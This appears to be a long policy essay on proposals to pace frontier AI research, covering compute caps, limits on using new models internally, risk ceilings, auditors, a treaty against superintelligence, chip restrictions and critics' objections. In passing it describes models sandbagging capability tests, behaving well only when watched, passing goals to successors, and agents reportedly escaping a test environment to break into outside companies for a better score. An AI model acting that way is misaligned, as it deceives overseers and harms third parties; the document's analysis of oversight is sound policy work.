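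Some uses are ambiguous, such as an AI company's use of its own models in its finance department. In these cases, felipecalerof would ask whether the company controls the compute and whether the results benefit R&D in some way. Casper and colleagues would have companies file itemised reports justifying each estimate and exemption, much as companies do for financial auditors.

Even with perfect accounting, a cap that applies equally to every company would restrain only those large enough to reach it. Smaller rivals could catch up, and all companies could keep learning from published research. felipecalerof concedes that slowing the field might require a cap on the field as a whole.

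### Four options for the US government

More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. A week later, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four options for starting in the US. Its authors had spent most of a week on the options and called them tentative.

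The options run from the easiest to the most demanding:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones;
- minimum shares of compute for outside customers and for published safety research;
- a rule that only older AI models may help with AI research;
- a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would estimate for each company.

The authors would introduce them roughly in that order, but would choose either the minimum shares or the rule on older models, since they see no need for both.

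The pause would be a stopgap while officials prepared something better. The government could impose it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. Auditors would have little to dispute, because any training run would be a violation. Companies could still generate large amounts of data just before the pause to train on once it ended, and their human researchers could still find more efficient ways to run existing models. The proposal would ideally let safety research continue, but an exemption would reopen the question of which research counts as safety.

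### Minimum shares for customers and safety

Under the second option, a company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for improving its models. IFP similarly describes pacing as moving compute and talent away from the riskiest automated research and towards customers, new applications and safety. It wants officials to work out guidelines for this in advance but does not think the evidence yet justifies putting them into effect.

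Anthropic's accounts give a sense of the scale. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. For 2025, Epoch AI gives $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference, a split of about 60 to 40. If that split still held, a $10 billion quarter would change as follows:

| Use of compute | At the 2025 split | Under the 70/25/5 rule |
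|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $4 billion | at least $7 billion |
| Published safety research | part of the $6 billion below | at least $2.5 billion |
| Other research and training | $6 billion, including all safety work | at most $0.5 billion |

Capability research would fall to about a twelfth of the R&D budget, although some of that budget already goes to safety. The company would have to sell 75% more inference, perhaps by cutting prices, or leave chips idle. Its safety allocation would be $10 billion a year, more than it spent on all compute in 2025.

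A percentage-based rule becomes looser in absolute terms as a company grows. Anthropic's compute spending has been rising about 4× a year. At that rate, the 5% share would grow from $0.5 billion a quarter to $6 billion in a little under two years, and the company would then be spending as much on capability research as it had on all its research before the rule. felipecalerof's cap would not loosen unless officials raised it. To counter this, the AI Futures Project would keep measuring what the models can do and raise the minimum shares if the models improve too quickly.

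Because so little capability research remains, a company could also gain a lot by cheating. If the company in the example relabelled $0.5 billion of research as inference, it would double its capability research, but the mislabelled spending would make up only 7% of its inference account. An auditor would need to measure customer use to within a few per cent to notice.

A company could cheat through real customers. It could sell inference to an outside firm, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. Or it could train new models on records of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would bar companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on any data they retain after serving customers. If penalties were harsh enough, employee interviews and whistleblower protection might be sufficient to enforce these rules. The AI Futures Project would prefer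 auditors who work inside the company with the access of a privileged employee and check that inference recorded as sold to customers really goes to outsiders.

Safety research is harder to define. Casper and colleagues would let a company exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, if it could justify the exemption to an auditor. The AI Futures Project expects this approach to fail for a large research programme, because most projects mix safety with capability and the company understands them far better than the regulator does. It would instead have auditors check that the research is published. Like Plan A's research transparency, this relies on a company gaining little from capability research that its competitors can read.

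That arrangement might lead companies to do less useful safety work, because they would not want to test safety methods on their newest training code if they then had to publish it. The proposal is to begin with a minimum of about 5%, low enough that little harm would follow if companies used all of it for capability work. Companies would publish all results and nearly all code, with exceptions for details such as a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold more, but the auditors would make sure that any capability gains were published. Once the system was producing useful safety research, the government could raise the minimum to 25%.

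Even then, the authors assume that safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of the company's compute would. In the example, that is $0.5 billion of the $2.5 billion, which would bring the company's effective spending on capability to $1 billion.

To adjust the shares, the government would need reliable measurements of capability. The AI Futures Project suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, together with some private tests that companies cannot prepare for. A company that feared a tighter limit might train its models to score badly on these tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Auditors could give a suspect model extra training on research tasks and see whether hidden ability emerged. They could also have other AI systems search the company's records for signs that it had trained a model to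 underperform.

### Research with older models

The third option restricts AI tools instead of compute. A company could use a model to conduct or assist AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The company could release a new model to the public immediately, but its own researchers would have to wait before using it for AI research.

METR's time-horizon measure gives a rough idea of the handicap. IFP reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, a nine-month-old model can complete tasks about 41% as long as the newest model can. If the doubling time fell to three and a half months, the figure would drop to 17%. The rule therefore becomes stricter automatically as progress accelerates.

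The AI Futures Project sees this as one of the rule's attractions. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could accept the rule without giving up much, because it will hardly matter if they are right. The rule would also reverse the usual order, in which a company uses a model internally before releasing it to the public. And it would delay when AI systems can sabotage research or shape their successors to share their goals.

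Auditors would have to examine what a new model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. A programmer who asks the newest model to fix a storage system may be helping the research team or only keeping a product running. The authors think auditors could learn to make this distinction with practice. The authors would prefer to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. The rules could instead keep the minimum share for published safety research and ban all other safety work, so that nobody could label ordinary research as "safety".

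In the comments on the AI Futures Project's post, one reader asked when a model's training ends. Developers often keep adjusting a model after its main training run. If every adjustment reset the date on which training ended, companies could not fix faults in an old model without losing the use of it. If adjustments did not count, a company could gradually turn an old model into a new one. A regulator could permit repairs that use a small amount of additional compute, but developers with efficient methods might still change a model a lot within that limit.

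The same reader worried that capabilities would build up without real-world evidence about whether the models were well aligned. Public release would supply some of that evidence, though ordinary customer use would not show how a model behaves when it has free access to a company's research systems.

Instead of counting months, the government could bar research use of any model above a certain capability score. That would avoid arguments about dates, but companies would again have a reason to make their models do badly on tests. The AI Futures Project considers this version more complicated.

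### A ceiling on risk

Compute shares and model ages measure danger only indirectly. Under the fourth option, several independent organisations would estimate the existential risk from each company's operations over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of these estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company to stay below a maximum. The AI Futures Project gives 1% a month as an example of a maximum and regards a good version of this system as the ideal.

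A risk ceiling would have the advantage of rewarding measures other than slowing down. Suppose a company catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor. A compute limit would slow the company's research but would not require the company to deal with that model. Under a risk ceiling, the company could lower its risk score by withdrawing the model, monitoring its other systems more closely, or moving to a design that is less efficient but easier to understand. If it had strong evidence that its work was safe, it could go faster.

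The 1% figure comes from an example about the period between the Automated Coder, the milestone at which AI fully automates software engineering, and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The authors suppose that regulation could cut the risk to 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, so if each carries the same independent risk r:

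1 − (1 − r)^54 = 0.40, which gives r ≈ 0.94%

That matches the paper's "roughly 1%" and confirms that the allowance is for each company. If 1% were the limit for the whole industry, the total over 18 months would be only about 17%.

The calculation works only if the dangerous period stays at 18 months, but regulation is meant to lengthen it. The authors think the US could slow down alone for about a year at most. Adding 12 months gives 90 company-months, so keeping total risk to 40% would allow each company only 0.57% a month. If the government kept the monthly limit at 1% and companies used all of it, total risk would be about 60%. The government must therefore either lower the monthly limit as the period gets longer or set a risk budget for the whole period and let companies draw on it. The authors expect risk to vary from month to month and to be lower early on, so they would set the maximum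 for any single month above the average.

They acknowledge that 1% is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Spread over the hours in a month, the proposed limit is about 14,000 times that rate, for an outcome that could include human extinction. Even so, they warn that companies might find it extremely difficult to get down to 1% once AI is improving very quickly.

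Nobody can check such estimates against experience. If a company's true risk were 1% a month, it would have an 89% chance of getting through a year without disaster. At half that risk, the chance would be 94%, so assessors would learn almost nothing from a disaster-free year about which estimate was right. They would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. They might count one from the moment a chief executive could no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or only after a billion deaths. The authors prefer an early threshold, since a government may be powerless by the time a late one is crossed.

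Companies that could persuade the assessors would not need to falsify their accounts. The AI Futures Project expects them to try, and says that institutions able to resist such pressure are difficult to build. A government could also use the system to punish a company it disliked, because nobody could prove that an unfavourable estimate was biased. Using several assessors and the same weights for everyone would help a little. Bribery is also possible under a compute rule, but someone could show that a compute record was false. These are strong reasons to begin with the cruder rules, as the AI Futures Project recommends, even though it thinks a well-run risk ceiling would be better.

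### Auditors and legal authority

All of these rules depend on people who can see what the companies are doing internally. IFP proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, place staff in frontier companies. It also proposes giving the centre at least $84 million a year, which is less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. The AI Futures Project leans towards independent auditors, perhaps with government certification. AI systems could do some of the auditors' reading, and the auditors could then wipe those systems' memories to protect commercial secrets.

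Neither organisation thinks domestic rules have to wait for new technology. IFP believes the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce them, whereas a reliable international agreement would currently need intrusive inspections or the closure of data centres. It says that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical methods for verifying how others use AI chips.

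The AI Futures Project also believes that the US government could require companies to pace themselves today with almost no preparation. A reader who knew administrative law in detail disputed this in the comments on the project's post. No existing statute mentions compute allocation or capability caps. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct industry, but Congress designed it to increase production, and a court might reject its use to restrict data centres. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act looks like a weaker basis since the Supreme Court ruled by six to three that it does not authorise peacetime tariffs. The reader estimated that passing a new law, setting up an agency and holding the usual period of public comment would take four to six years. At the time, the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the Automated Coder ranged from 2027 to 2030.

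Another commenter replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that officials had already pressed AI companies to change their plans in 2026 without any statute. Both points suggest that a short pause is feasible. They offer less support for the feasibility of the other options, which require auditors to have detailed access for years, even when a company is unwilling to give it.

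Another commenter noted that the only working example of such access, METR's access to Anthropic, is voluntary, so a company could cooperate while the findings did it little harm and withdraw when an audit threatened its research. Someone replied that bank examiners do not have this problem, because the law lets them arrive unannounced and banks cannot really refuse them.

The AI Futures Project recommends starting with trials. The government and companies would test each option now, especially a safety minimum of 5–20%, and agree in advance on who the auditors would be and what they could see. Trials would show whether auditors can tell research from inference, but would not give them a right to stay, so several readers also wanted someone to start drafting a bill.

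## The case for restricting chips or stopping the research

Some people who fear superintelligence consider a cap on AI research too weak, because companies could still do some research, or too hard to run, because officials would have to work out how much they were doing. One camp would restrict the supply of chips, which inspectors can find and count, and leave research on algorithms unrestricted. Another would restrict chips and ban the research too.

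### Fewer chips instead of slower algorithms

In the discussion after the release of *AI 2040*, someone at Lightcone, which had helped produce the scenario, proposed a rival plan to the AI Futures Project. "Plan A*" keeps much of Plan A but reverses its main choice. Governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips and let researchers keep improving algorithms, expecting progress to be much slower when researchers have few chips for experiments. The proposer thought that in many scenarios this alone would gain 15–30 years. Another participant counted it among about five plans that could compete with the published one.

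The proposer gave no calculation, but a rough one shows what the claim requires. Suppose superintelligence needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best models, and the physical compute for training stays where it is. Algorithms would then have to supply the whole thousandfold gain:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Years to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|
| 10× | 3 |
| 3× | 6.3 |
| 1.58× | 15 |
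| 1.26× | 30 |

Most estimates of the recent pace of algorithmic progress fall between 3× and 10× a year, so on this assumption a chip limit would hold off superintelligence for 15 years only if it slowed that progress severely. Less slowing would be needed if superintelligence required a larger gain. For a millionfold gain, 2.5× a year would be slow enough.

The argument for restricting chips is that governments could tell whether they had succeeded. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the supply chain is very narrow. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print them. Governments that controlled the output of any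 one of these companies could limit most of the world's supply, although China is building its own supply chain.

### Dismantling the supply chain

The commenter who had imagined regulators struggling with an Indian training dataset made a stronger proposal. China, the US and its allies would destroy many of their existing AI chips, the factories that make them, the EUV machines, and the equipment that makes EUV machines. They would also disperse the companies' engineering teams so that the know-how disappeared. Governments would then mainly have to prevent anyone from building another advanced chip factory.

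The main advantage of dismantling is that governments would have time to revive the deal if it failed. Under Plan A, the race that followed a failure might be over in days. The commenter expects that after dismantling, countries working at full speed would need 10–20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train frontier models again. Scher and colleagues guess a decade or more. They would still keep the chips running under inspection, because they think inspectors can track them and a complete shutdown would deprive people of a lot of useful AI.

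The commenter thought the financial loss would be at most about twice the loss under Plan A, which also cancels growth that investors are counting on. Someone objected that Plan A delays this growth by ten years, while a long halt might delay it by a hundred, which is far more than twice as bad. The commenter largely accepted this, but still expected Plan A to start with a crash 30–50% as large, because investors would see research stop and not know whether governments would let it resume.

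The AI Futures Project described dismantling as a variant of Plan S, a long shutdown that it offers as an alternative to Plan A, and said it might be as good as Plan A or better. Its main worry was secret projects. A country with 100,000 hidden chips would gain little advantage under Plan A, but those chips might be decisive if everyone else had given up AI. By 2040 a secret project might have improved its algorithms ten- to a hundredfold and be a few years from automating AI research, while governments were still arguing about how to restart.

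A gain of that size over ten years is 1.26× to 1.58× a year. The worry therefore holds even if a chip shortage slows research as much as Plan A* requires in the thousandfold example.

The commenter was less afraid of secret projects, arguing that only the US or China could hide 100,000 chips, and that two governments frightened enough to blow up their own factories would probably not want to try. Spies would have a better than 70% chance of discovering such a project, and bombing would very likely follow. A secret superintelligence would also lack the huge data centres, robots and drone armies that it could take over under Plan A.

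Another participant replied that if AI looked more dangerous, the two countries would agree on a lower limit, but each would still be tempted to gain power by exceeding it. The commenter answered that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when they would benefit from breaking them.

The commenter's best point, which holds regardless of anyone's motives, is that a project's chips would wear out. The commenter believes most chips fail after about five years of use, and nobody would be making replacements after dismantling. A project that ran all its chips continuously from 2030 would have few left by 2040. It could keep some in storage, but then it would have fewer to use at any one time.

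### A treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely. Their draft treaty would stop both larger training runs and the research that makes smaller ones more powerful. The US and China would lead a coalition of as many countries as possible, and the halt might last for decades. They think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the US paused alone.

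The treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so nobody could train either of those 2025 models again. People could still use existing models, but any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

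The authors dislike restricting research, but they think the compute limits would fail without it. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as they assume, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers.

The 16-chip allowance shows how quickly this could happen. If each H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it would be 243 times as high after five years. The same 16 chips could then train, in about ten months and without inspection, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today. Progress may be slower than that if the treaty also cuts the compute available for experiments, but this would only postpone the problem.

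Sudden advances would give less warning. The Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress at the assumed rate. Researchers might also find an approach to AI that needs far less compute than current methods. People learn from much less data than today's models, which may be evidence that much more efficient algorithms exist.

### What the treaty would ban, and how inspectors would check

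The draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the treaty harder to verify. It names four kinds:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capability or dramatically reduce the compute needed;
- ways to spread training across many sites, or otherwise to get round the thresholds;
- advances in making AI chips;
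- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars, could continue as long as it did not advance general capabilities. An international office would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which researchers could do under monitoring, and "banned" work. It could change the definitions as the field changed. How much research was restricted would depend on how the office interpreted "significantly" and "dramatically", since a cheaper way to train a model for drug discovery might also work for a chatbot.

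The office would have an easier job than the regulators in the story about India, who had to work out whether a new technique mattered. The treaty would let inspectors limit medium-sized training runs to a list of approved methods. Using an unlisted method would break the rules, and the new method would be evidence that someone had done banned research.

Governments would track researchers to find research done without a large data centre. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work on banned topics and monitor where they went next. They would also place auditors in organisations whose work resembled banned research. Informants could receive money and asylum.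 If the coalition suspected a site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

The authors concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could escape notice. Such a group might discover a method that needs little compute, so the ban is weakest against one of the dangers the authors use to justify it.

Automated research also makes verification harder, because AI systems now do part of AI research and inspectors can't learn about that work by tracking researchers' jobs. Inspectors would have to monitor how people used existing models, which the authors consider much harder than detecting new training runs. The authors wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable of contributing much to the development of superintelligence through inference. But they warned that verification would become harder, and perhaps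 impossible, the longer governments waited.

### Keeping new methods secret

The MIRI draft would also forbid anyone to publish, teach or fund banned research. It suggests that governments start with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone outside government. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

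One commenter on Plan A wanted to make sharing advanced AI research a crime and let only researchers with security clearances see it. Ideally, the commenter would dissolve the AI companies and make it illegal to fund or train AI researchers. The commenter argued that most scientific and technical progress over the past 200 years has come from people giving their insights away, so progress would slow dramatically if each discovery stayed inside the laboratory that made it.

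The AI Futures Project objected that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. The commenter answered that the public would need to judge new models only if companies kept making them, but accepted that the objection would be more persuasive if a complete ban never won enough support.

A complete ban would still require public judgement about when to end it. The MIRI draft suggests waiting for an established consensus that alignment methods work. Researchers would find it harder to reach that consensus if they could not openly discuss how to train the next generation of models.

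### How long a halt could last

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty, like Plan A's deal, might eventually fail. They imagine leaders having to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence first against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. They think even five years under the treaty might reduce the danger substantially, but they would prepare for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

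If the halt collapsed, its benefit would depend on how people had used the time. One participant in the Plan A discussion argued that a halt which neither advanced AI nor used it heavily for useful work would achieve much less than Plan A, even if the race afterwards was slow. Under Plan A, AI systems would work on alignment for years. The MIRI authors consider this an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be untrustworthy or not good enough, and more capable ones are more dangerous.

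Another participant would use the extra decades to make people more intelligent, for example through genetics. One of the plan's writers replied that raising the whole population's intelligence would take at least 30 or 40 years, and that smarter people might build superintelligence faster.

The commenter who wanted to dismantle the chip industry hoped that politics would improve over a century, as it has in Europe since 1926. If the great powers of 2126 got along as well as France and Germany do now, restarting AI would be much safer. But Europe's century of improvement included a world war in its first two decades, and a shutdown of AI might not last through another one.

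### Moratoriums on data centres

Banning new data centres is a cruder way to limit compute, but in the US it has got further politically than any of these treaties. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on 25 March. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres nationwide. The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", as well as sites above 20 megawatts with equipment typical of AI. A 20-megawatt site can run more than 10,000 H100s, so that threshold is much higher than the MIRI draft's.

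The bill cites warnings about loss of control, including computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will "wipe us out". It would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws, which would make it harder for companies to build abroad instead. But companies could keep running existing data centres and use them to search for better algorithms.

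The moratorium would end once Congress passed laws meeting a long list of conditions, including union jobs and stable electricity bills. The condition closest to MIRI's concerns is a federal safety review of AI products before release. A company could avoid that review by keeping its most capable model for its own researchers, the use that most worries supporters of a speed limit.

Congress showed little interest in a data centre moratorium at first. *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported in July that a House committee was about to vote on energy rules for data centres, with no moratorium under consideration. The House later passed a bill to protect consumers from the energy costs, but a Democratic senator blocked it because he thought it was too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*.

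Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Two weeks later, a group of current and incoming House Democrats gathered outside the Capitol to call for the moratorium (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Its supporters are still far from a majority. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) examined 393 winning candidates for Congress and found that 16% supported a ban or moratorium, including 23% of Democrats and 3% of Republicans. These figures count candidates who wanted one only at state or local level. The Trump administration wants more data centres, and the current bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January.

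States and towns have moved faster. On 14 July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on new data centres, which covers those that need more than 50 megawatts and lasts up to a year (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026; Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton, *Coming to a county near you*, 2026). More than a third of the governors elected in November support bans or moratoriums.

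A company can respond to a local ban by building elsewhere, so these measures will do little to limit compute unless many large states adopt them together. Joint adoption is no longer far-fetched. Stock and Thornton (2026) reported in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting* that states seeking a pause account for about two-fifths of planned US data center capacity.

Much of the support, however, comes from people worried about electricity bills, water and pollution. New York's wider package would make developers of large data centres contribute to grid upgrades. Companies could satisfy many of these people by paying for their own power and water, without slowing their research.

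## The case against deliberate limits

Anyone who proposes a limit on AI research assumes that AI will otherwise become dangerous soon and that slowing it down will help. Many critics reject the first assumption. Others expect AI to become very powerful but think a limit would teach researchers little, give governments too much control, or let a rival take the lead. Most of these critics were responding to Plan A. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes many of their posts in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, usually to argue with them.

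### Doubts that superintelligence is near

The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that Plan A seemed so implausible that he didn't know where to start. He saw "an epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent and people like him who don't, and said each side finds the other's intuition baffling. His doubts go back at least to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, in which AI transforms the world within about three years. In *Three great articles on the modest pace of AI progress*, Lee (2025) predicted no "fast takeoff" in 2027. It is too early to check that prediction. Mowshowitz admits he has found no argument that persuades people like Lee, and agrees that anyone who shares Lee's view should oppose Plan A.

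The computer scientist Cal Newport argues more bluntly, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible. He dismisses the idea that models will design their own successors as a trope from the 1960s that lets people avoid technical detail. That charge is harder to defend now that AI does much of the routine work of AI development. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Newport could still answer that writing code is the easier part of inventing a better kind of AI.

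Ramez Naam, a technology writer, said that "steep power law diminishing returns" make a runaway improvement in software improbable. Under a power law, each further gain takes a multiple of the resources the last one took. If a model's error rate fell with the tenth root of compute, for example, halving it would take about 1,000 times as much compute, and halving it again would take another 1,000-fold increase. Naam said he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control, and AI with plausibly antisocial aims.

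Mowshowitz replied that good models of such a takeoff already exist, and that AI could become dangerous without improving through software alone. Diminishing returns don't settle the question either. Suppose that AI systems do the research in Whitfill and colleagues' equation, and that their total effort grows in step with algorithmic efficiency, A. The equation then becomes:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β+λ)

Efficiency growth accelerates if λ (the returns to research effort) is larger than β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) and slows if λ is smaller. Returns can diminish in both cases, so Naam's conclusion depends on two values that researchers have not determined precisely. Tadepalli's simulations don't settle the question either, since about half of them ended in a self-sustaining explosion.

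Other sceptics expect capable AI to change the world slowly. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by Ajeya Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Cotra summarises Narayanan's view that the outside world already imposes a limit. Developers have to test a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent in real conditions, wait for it to fail, and find people willing to be test subjects. A reader of Mowshowitz's survey who deploys AI for a living similarly cited liability, procurement and unwritten knowledge. In this reader's experience, better models have so far required companies to use more people to deploy them. New companies built around AI might displace the old ones, but historically that has taken decades.

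Séb Krier, who leads policy development for advanced AI at Google DeepMind, likewise doubts that the economy will grow by 50% in 2032. In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) finds Plan A's economic case weak even if one accepts its technological case.

These obstacles would matter less to automated AI research, which a company can do in its own data centres without persuading a hospital or an insurer to change anything. Research could therefore move very fast even if adoption elsewhere is slow.

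In the comments on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one reader suggested that most people who doubt explosive growth agree with its authors about what AI will be able to do, and disagree only about how much difference that would make. But one of Plan A's authors, who expects vast numbers of AI systems to think 100 or 1,000 times as fast as people, had said that critics who cite real-world bottlenecks usually turn out to be imagining much weaker systems.

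Krier disagrees partly over what form advanced AI will take. He rejects what he calls the "Sand God" view, in which superintelligence is a single entity with drives of its own, and he doubts that it will arrive in one uncontrollable leap. The authors replied that they expect many AI systems with different goals, and an explosion that unfolds smoothly over months or years.

A limit might be worthwhile even without superintelligence. Another of Mowshowitz's readers thought that the risk of mass cyberattacks could justify a pause until countries had agreed on rules for releasing models. Such a pause would be shorter and less burdensome than Plan A.

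### What an earlier pause would have taught

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, thinks events have discredited the idea of delaying AI to gain time. He asked what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Claude Mythos safe, the Anthropic model that by April 2026 could find and exploit security flaws people had missed for nearly two decades. Tabarrok argued that alignment has improved alongside capability and will probably keep improving, because customers want AI they can control. He would not give up property rights or hand power to new institutions without "an extremely clear vision of the risks and solutions".

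Krier similarly thinks that people have to develop a technology to understand it, and that a pause at GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have left the world far worse off.

The AI Futures Project agrees about GPT-2. It wants companies to keep going until they reach roughly the most capable AI that people can still control, and then pause, because researchers learn more during a pause when they have better models to study. Thomas Larsen told Tabarrok that he had misdescribed the plan. Tabarrok answered that the plan's first recommendation was still "Buy Time".

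His argument is much stronger against an early halt than against a speed limit. Under a speed limit, companies would still build the models that researchers need, and researchers would have longer to study each one. The 2023 open letter did not depend on foreseeing Mythos either, since the protocols and audits it called for could have applied to later models.

Tabarrok's faith in the market also has a weakness. Mowshowitz pointed out that markets provide too little protection against harms that fall on outsiders, and a company whose AI caused a catastrophe would suffer only part of the harm. Customers will complain about a model that ignores their instructions, but they may never notice one that behaves well only when someone is watching.

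Recent evidence also casts doubt on whether safety is keeping up. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". Pachocki hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until they have shared safety standards. His view is compatible with Tabarrok's claim that safety has improved, but not with the conclusion that companies can leave the rest to the market.

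### Liberty and the power of the state

Krier has suggested that people's reactions to AI policy depend mostly on whether they fear a takeover by AI, companies or governments. Naam and Krier are especially worried about governments.

Naam went through Plan A's restrictions one by one and concluded that they violate at least "the spirit of the 1st and 4th Amendments", which protect free speech and limit government searches. He accepted that the plan was meant to prevent authoritarianism but called its proposals "profoundly authoritarian". He would prefer more safety research, more transparency and third-party audits, in a society where companies and governments continue to check one another's power.

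Krier argues that states have caused more of the horrors of the past than businesses have. If a government can tap data-centre networks and shut down most training, a later government can use the same equipment for repression. He notes that Plan A's inspections would catch a country that broke the deal but were not designed to catch officials who abused their powers. He also compares the plan to central planning, with a "cadre of elites" deciding which research to allow. Except for a few dangers such as engineered pathogens, he would let societies deal with problems by trial and error, as they usually have.

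The blogger 1a3orn expects AI to become very important but still objects to the monitoring. According to 1a3orn's *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, Plan A would guarantee private use, with no record of what customers ask, on computing power equal to only 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. A further 100 million would offer a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and up to 100 billion would offer none, so about a millionth of the total would be fully private. The plan also bans new advanced open-weight models, which people could run on their own machines. So anyone who wanted to use a leading AI to start a business or run for office would probably have to do it on a computer the government could monitor.

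The AI Futures Project replies that the US government already has most of these powers. A president could take over a company using the Defense Production Act or block a model's release using export controls. Under Plan A, the public and foreign governments would see much of what only officials and companies can see now. More companies and countries would also have frontier AI, which would make it harder for any one of them to dominate.

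One reader found this unconvincing, because a president who tried to use those powers today would face political backlash and might lose in court. Plan A would remove some of these obstacles by making government involvement routine. One of its authors conceded that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects governments to do the job badly.

On privacy, an author told 1a3orn that the plan would still work with a much larger private share and without the ban on open-weight models. That would answer much of the objection if governments honoured it. But another commenter argued that any plan that protects people from concentrated power has a nearly identical version without that protection, which the governments in charge would always prefer. The US and China could keep the inspections and drop the privacy rules, and nobody else could stop them.

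The liberty objection is weaker against a cap on research compute at a few American companies. Auditors would not need to read what customers wrote, and people could still run open models at home. The cap would restrict researchers' freedom to run experiments, but much less than a rule about what they may study or publish would.

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Naam compares Plan A with a future in which companies develop AI at full speed and nothing goes badly wrong. If AI is as dangerous as the authors believe, nobody can choose that future. Naam does not believe AI is that dangerous, so much of their dispute about liberty depends on their dispute about superintelligence.

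### Rivals who would not slow down

Some people who would like AI to slow down still oppose doing it alone. Axios describes their problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which two parties acting in their own interests both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or race, with these made-up payoffs:

| | B slows down | B races |
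|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

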